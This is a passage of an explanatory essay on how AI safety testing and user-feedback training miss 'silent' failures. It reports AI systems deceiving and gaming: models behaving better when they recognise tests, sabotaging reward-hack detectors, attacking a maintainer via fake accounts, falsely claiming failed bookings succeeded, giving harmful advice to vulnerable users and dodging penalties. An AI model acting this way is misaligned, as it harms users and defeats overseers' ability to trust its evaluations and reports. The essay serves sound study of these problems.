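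In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude arguably had reason to think its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1%.

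One result looks a little like concealment. When researchers interrupted the transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions could do real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small and found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

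The finding about concealment doesn't cover the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The model clearly used deception, but it did so against the maintainer and to carry out the exercise it had been given.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Its findings do not appear to be public yet. In October, METR published a lighter assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's own risk report.

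noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its completed investigation of the OpenAI breach were spoofed. A company that searches transcripts will find only the misconduct they accurately record, no matter how many it searches.

### Good answers in chat, misconduct at work

A model can pass a safety test without recognising it as a test. This can happen if the test resembles the conversations in which the model learned to behave well, but its real work doesn't.

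In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that were open to such cheating. The model learned reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious actors. When they had it work on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

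The researchers then gave the model RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts. It behaved well on tests that resembled chat, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have recorded a success. Safety training on more varied prompts was one of the remedies that worked.

Models that nobody has deliberately made to misbehave show a similar gap. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code to the maintainer. They edited the model's summary of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.

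With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, yet it still attacked in every sample with all 16. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people.

This can happen even if a model isn't hiding its intentions from testers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the details of Mythos 5's training needed to check this. Either way, the effect on the score is the same for a developer who relies on questions.

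One objection to MacDiarmid and colleagues' results is that they chose tasks the model could cheat on and told it how. Later work by Anthropic partly answers this. The company trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. So heavy exposure to flawed training tasks can produce serious misconduct, but Anthropic's ordinary training had not produced this kind. The margin of safety depends on how well a company filters its tasks. In a review that began in April, Anthropic flagged problems in over 10% of the environments it was using.

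### How much recognising a test changes the score

Developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic has reported in its cards for some time that its models recognise when they are being tested. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, it describes the rates as significant and adds that the model does not always put its suspicion into words. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

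cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An AI investigator examined each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

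As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The share of affected transcripts isn't enough to work this out. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts (an invented figure), and in another 43% the model recognises a test and behaves well. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in that 43% as often as in the remaining 57%, the true rate is 1/0.57, or about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all of that 43%, the true rate is 44%. The second case is extreme, but a scenario that offers an obvious temptation is probably also easier to recognise as a test.

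Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they compared eight models. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the reasons models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
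| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

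Anthropic's scores fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for its successors. Over the same period, its models became much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

If Mythos 5.1 were as prone to attack as Mythos 5 and held back only when it recognised the test, it would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to bring its attack rate down to 0.3%. That would be hard to do so consistently, so some of the improvement may well be real. But it is also hard to rule out, because models can recognise a test without writing that they have.

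Anthropic's newer models scored much worse in the company's own version of the exercise. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. In every run where the newer models took a severely harmful action, they had correctly stated that their surroundings were fake.

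Recognising an artificial situation can therefore raise or lower a model's score. Models generally behave better when they suspect their conduct is being tested, but a model that decides its targets are simulated may do things it would otherwise refuse. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

These figures may be accurate without showing scheming. Recognising that a scenario is staged is often just accurate reading, and the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude call it "fine and good" to flag a suspected test. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may have no plan to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't know how often the conditions it staged, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in ordinary use. Few benchmarks test whether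 a model deceives its evaluators, so much of the evidence comes from set-ups that researchers designed to bring out misconduct.

The sceptic's case is weaker when it dismisses misconduct because the model thought its targets were fake, since Mythos 5 also wrote that real people and companies were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

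## What training on user approval does to failures that users cannot see

Searching transcripts finds failures that a model has already learned, but training can make those failures harder to find. RLHF favours whichever wrong answers raters find most convincing, whereas an error that a team merely neglects stays as noticeable as it was. Under RLHF, the detection rate d therefore falls even if the prevalence p stays the same.

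### How behaviour looks to the rater

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what an AI system does. In their main example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log file. The assistant can install CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips, in the normal way, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add a short command that hides error messages. If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

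Let s be a complete run, meaning everything that happened on the machine, and let G(s) be its true value to the user. The observation function O gives what the rater sees of a run, so here O(s) is the log. The rater can only guess which run produced that log. If B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater gives to run s′ after reading the log, the run looks as if it is worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

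where the sum covers every possible run s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "install CUDA and hide any errors". Its true value, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces. J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same runs, or how good the policy looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons between runs, favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs.

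Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working CUDA installation is worth 10 points, a failed one with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed one with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user has no message to help fix it. Skipping CUDA is worth 0, and the installation works half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, so the rater values such a log at −0.6.

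| Policy | True value (J) | Value as it looks to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks almost twice as good to the rater. This would change only if the rater gave a hidden failure a probability of more than 83%. Lang and colleagues simulated this kind of training with their own numbers, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point their formula predicted.

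### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater overestimates a run if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing the average size of a policy's errors with that of the truly best policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if raters overestimate it more and it has a higher J_obs. The policy that hides the CUDA errors is an example, since the rater overestimates it by 2.7 points on average and doesn't overestimate the honest installation. "Deceptive" here means that the behaviour systematically creates false beliefs and that training rewards it for doing so. The word doesn't imply that the assistant intends anything.

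A policy shows overjustification relative to another if raters underestimate it less but its true value J is lower. The assistant gives up something the user wants in order to make its good work visible. For example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, adds nothing to the log by default, so a suspicious rater may think the assistant skipped it. The assistant can prove that the installation worked by turning on detailed logging, but this produces a long log that the user would rather not have. If the rater is suspicious enough, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

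If a more trusting rater assumes that silence means success, the assistant gets the highest score by not installing NumPy at all, because then no error message can appear.

The central theorem concerns cases where RLHF picks the wrong policy: the one with the highest J_obs isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't have the highest J_obs. The policy that RLHF favours must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

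J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that RLHF favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the difference J_obs − J is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate the favoured policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

Deceptive inflation can turn a visible failure into a silent one. A user who sees errors in the log knows that CUDA is missing and can complain or try again, but if the errors are hidden, the user may not notice the failure until a program that needs CUDA won't start.

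### Conditions for avoiding the problem

The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same log, and that the training method treats raters as if they had seen the whole run. It also assumes that raters are fairly consistent, preferring run a to run b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is how much more valuable a looks and β is how reliably the rater acts on such differences. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate like this, but expect them to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem describes the result of training with unlimited data. It doesn't show how much harm shorter training does, and developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

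The most direct remedy is to let raters see everything that matters, since G_obs then equals G. For example, a developer could run a script that checks whether CUDA works after each run and shows the rater the result. The problem also disappears if raters know the assistant's exact policy and reason perfectly about its consequences, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

A training method can sometimes correct for what raters can't see. It needs an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, B, to work backwards from their choices to the true values. The choices contain enough information for this in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off. The ratings therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A training method could wrongly assign a very high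 value to success with hidden errors and still be consistent with every rating.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction with simulated raters in four cases where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify and differ from person to person. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler measure of training the reward model only on what the rater saw. This prevents the reward model from linking a rater's praise to events the rater didn't know about. *RLHS* (2025) delays the ratings, which deals with the related problem of users misjudging an answer's consequences.

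### Evaluators' accuracy before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first direct evidence from human evaluators that RLHF can make errors harder to notice. The experiments used small models, with about 7 billion parameters. In a reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argue for its choice. In a programming task, it had to solve a difficult Python exercise.

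For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the exercise. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests in a pilot study.

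35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they rejected, before and after RLHF |
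|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators' approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After task-specific training, the readers did worse than chance. The right-hand column shows how often people who were looking for mistakes found them, and this rate fell by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues calculated it from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the fall.

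The evaluators' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with selective quotations or convincing invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all three to five of these tests, whereas faulty programs from before training typically failed the first one. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

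When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with roughly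 the original set-up, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the reading task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Their budget covered only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

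In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen's team replies that shortened inputs are common in training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper doesn't mention this and presents the set-up as standard practice.

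The reply has some merit, because Lang and colleagues analysed the case where raters can't check an answer. But the model was also missing the evidence, which a developer would normally treat as a bug. The human results still validly measure how much those particular models misled people, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads them. The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of the exercises and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

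The corrected experiment also did not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose they did, and evaluators rejected 53.3% of wrong answers before training and 29.8% afterwards, as in the original experiment. Of every 100 answers, 51 would be wrong before training and 28 afterwards. Wrong answers that evaluators rejected would fall from about 27 to 8, but those they accepted would fall only from about 24 to 20. Training would have made the model much better overall, but it would have cut visible errors by about 70% and silent ones by only 17%.

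### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Paid evaluators are strangers to the model, so it can learn only what works on evaluators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and training on their reactions, as OpenAI partly did for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew, can teach a model to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. (Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen's experiment.)

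The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. It talked to users played by another language model, which rated each reply from the user's point of view. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's summary, describes a 10-point scale for these ratings. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations, which they treated as thumbs-up, and away from the worst-rated, which they treated as thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with the new version.

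In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book. Claiming success is deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, and it emerged from training only on ratings by users who couldn't see the tool.

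In another scenario, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs and showed that they wanted to give in. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. Since most real people probably wouldn't reward this, Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, so it could use other cues.

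Even if the model harmed every vulnerable user, the average rate of harmful advice across all users would rise by only two percentage points, and the vulnerable users would give it good ratings. A fixed set of test prompts could miss the harm entirely if none of them contained the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models, and the scores often hardly changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of the users in training rewarded it, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

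One of the two remedies they tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy worked.

The other remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably across the scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users will discover a false booking by the time they reach the airport, but those who decide against a trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

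The judge may have removed only the lies it detected, so subtler tactics still earned good ratings. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) also found that deception depended on how many lies were detected. With one training method, models gave deceptive answers to the great majority of questions when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, although another method produced far less deception.

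These experiments show what can happen if some users reward harmful behaviour and the model can identify them. They don't show how common such users are, or that any commercial product has learned to target them. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble. They describe one scenario, in which users tried something harmful and had a good experience, as unrealistic. The largest model they tested, Google's Gemma-2, had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. But the 2% assumption is plausible, because real Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions.

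### How companies train on real reactions

Developers now rely on raters' opinions for only part of a model's training. In coding and mathematics, they can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, which directly favors correct work, but only as far as the check is complete. In Wen's programming task, an automatic test supplied the reward, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Conversation and advice rarely have an automatic check, so human approval still matters most there.

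Two projects at Meta show how companies have trained on user approval. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions from real users. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest on these reactions received 28% more hearts than the version trained without them. Its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%, even though helpfulness had the same weight in training as before. The chatbot also started saying goodbye too early, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

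The researchers found the goodbyes, a visible fault, by reading the output. They also noticed that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on its scores did little to favour factual answers. The metrics reported for the three versions don't include factual accuracy, so they don't show whether silent errors became more common.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious way to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because data on users' behaviour was too noisy. Predictions of whether a user would click thumbs-up or keep chatting only helped to select training examples. This reduces the risk that a model learns to exploit particular users, but the annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, not by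 whether they were true.

Such a company can catch a version that users respond to less well, such as version 12 of the 15. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, conversation depth, the company's measure of engagement, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward, learning quirks of the reward model rather than what people liked. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. These checks flag version 12 because users responded less well to it. A version that made its mistakes more convincing might have passed both checks and increased engagement.

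In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures. It caught the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

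Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code are less forgiving. The argument is fair for failures that stop someone's work but weaker for security holes, which ChatGPT users rarely raised in the conversations described earlier. In an A/B test, training on user responses reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and increased the share of Composer's edits that users kept by 2.3%. Better code would produce both changes, but so would code whose faults took longer to notice. Cursor also runs coding tests on each new version before release, and these can be used to distinguish between the two explanations for the faults they cover.

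## How attention to tone shapes release decisions and accuracy

OpenAI was already using offline evaluations, A/B tests and expert testers when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Its published account reports the results of most of these checks, so readers can trace a silent failure from training to launch.

### The decision to launch

The update combined several changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. Another of the changes added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had some reason to value these clicks, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse. OpenAI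 gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

Offline evaluations of the finished model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", worried about its tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The tests for hallucination and deception generally did not block launches.

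OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The testers' attention to tone had helped them sense a problem, but it may also have made the problem sound like a matter of taste. A manager can easily overrule a tester who dislikes a model's style, but would find it harder to ignore a report that the model endorses bad decisions.

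The Decoder gives a more critical account. It reports that users in the A/B tests returned more often to a version known internally as "HH". The team responsible for tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement. If this account is right, staff had detected the failure before launch, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy had not been explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing.

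### Four days from launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds" but not the new reward. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

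This episode complicates the argument that user reactions hide silent failures. Behaviour that had seemed successful in the A/B test looked like a serious fault after the public launch, and reactions helped expose it within days.

Scale is one likely reason that users complained publicly about the flattery after launch but not during testing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If, hypothetically, one user in 100,000 recognised the flattery and posted about it, a test with 50,000 users would probably produce no posts, while the full launch would produce about 5,000. The average rating could be equally high in both groups.

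Flattery is also easier to notice when an answer is posted publicly than in an A/B test, where the person rating the answer is the person it flatters. Strangers have no reason to enjoy the praise, and the readers in Rehani and colleagues' study easily recognised high levels of sycophancy in other people's conversations. Press interest added to the pressure. On 30 April, Willison (2025) wrote that he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem.

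The public is less likely to notice other silent failures. Many users received the flattery, and it was extreme enough for a stranger to recognize at a glance in a screenshot. The wrong answer about ibuprofen would look much like the right one. Milder sycophancy may also escape notice. The Decoder reported that the March version OpenAI restored had sycophancy problems too.

### What OpenAI promised to change

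In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The fuller account of 2 May added changes to the release process:

- include tests for sycophancy in the checks before a launch
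- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is indirect or impressionistic and the A/B results look good
- give more weight to what testers find when they chat with a model
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback
- improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better check whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how they should behave
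- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The second item deals most directly with what went wrong, because it lets a tester's doubts outweigh good ratings. The alpha phase is less promising because volunteers may enjoy a flattering model as much as the A/B users did. None of this establishes whether the company has changed its release rules in practice.

### Training models to be warm

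The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show what a friendlier tone does to accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They had GPT-4o make the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, and human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

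The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, and GPT-4o graded their answers. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

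The paper's abstract instead gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has more detailed results that help reconcile the figures. The table shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose, depending on what the user added to the question.

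| Model | Question only | User is sad | User states a wrong belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried adding other messages to the questions, such as anger or a remark that the answer was critical for the user's career. The error rate rose by more than 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and message. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases, most of them from Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small. The 7.4-point figure is the average for questions with nothing added.

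When users said they were sad, the warm models' average increase in errors grew to 11.9 points. The growth came from three of the five models. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small had smaller increases with sad users than with the question alone. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, one original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and said that declassified documents supported the escape.

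Standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on such tests would have concluded that making its models friendlier had almost no downside.

To check whether any retraining would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the message.

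A model can improve in a quality that people notice while making more errors that they probably don't. On the questions with nothing added, GPT-4o's error rate rose from about 8.2% to 12.2%, an increase of about half. A metric based on how friendly the model seemed would have recorded only the improvement. The experiment did not measure how many of the extra errors users would notice, because no users saw the answers.

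Some of the extra errors may have replaced refusals. The original Llama-70B declined to answer medical questions 633 times and the warm version 50 times, and the researchers left refusals out of these error rates. If the original tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, its error rate is misleadingly low. But users notice a refusal, so even then the warm version would have replaced some visible failures with silent ones.

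### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the retraining itself caused much of the drop in accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with the original ChatGPT answers and once with warm rewrites. The models trained on the original answers also got worse. One of them, Llama-8B, fell from 39% to 25% in mathematics and from 74% to 65% in truthfulness. On the four sets of questions both teams used, the warm models did better than those trained on the original answers in seven of twelve comparisons and worse in four.

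These results don't necessarily contradict the cold control. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which may be easier to damage, and about ten times as many conversations. The cold rewrites may also have made answers more direct and therefore more accurate, which would have hidden some of the harm from retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues made no cold version of Mistral-Small, the model with the largest increase in errors on plain questions. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues tested truthfulness and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for a warm tone to soften a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues found the extra errors in free-text answers.

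Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had mixed effects. In the preprint, it made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions and Qwen-32B 4.1 points less accurate.

Retraining a model to sound warmer can therefore probably raise its error rate, but it is less certain that warmth is the cause. Either way, a company that measures only tone sets out to change the style and ends up with more errors, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. When Shi and colleagues also trained warm models on 4,803 examples that resembled their test tasks, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared. Llama-8B's truthfulness score did not change. But all three models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. Matching the tone to the task, such as using a firm tone to correct the user, gave all three models better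 honesty scores than constant warmth did.

### The complaints about GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. On 12 August GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional".

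The anger was only partly about tone. Users had also lost the choice of older models, and Altman said a fault in the system that switches between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on launch day. But the change of 15 August dealt only with tone, and OpenAI kept working on tone afterwards. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the new model as "now warmer" and said users had made clear that AI should be enjoyable to talk to.

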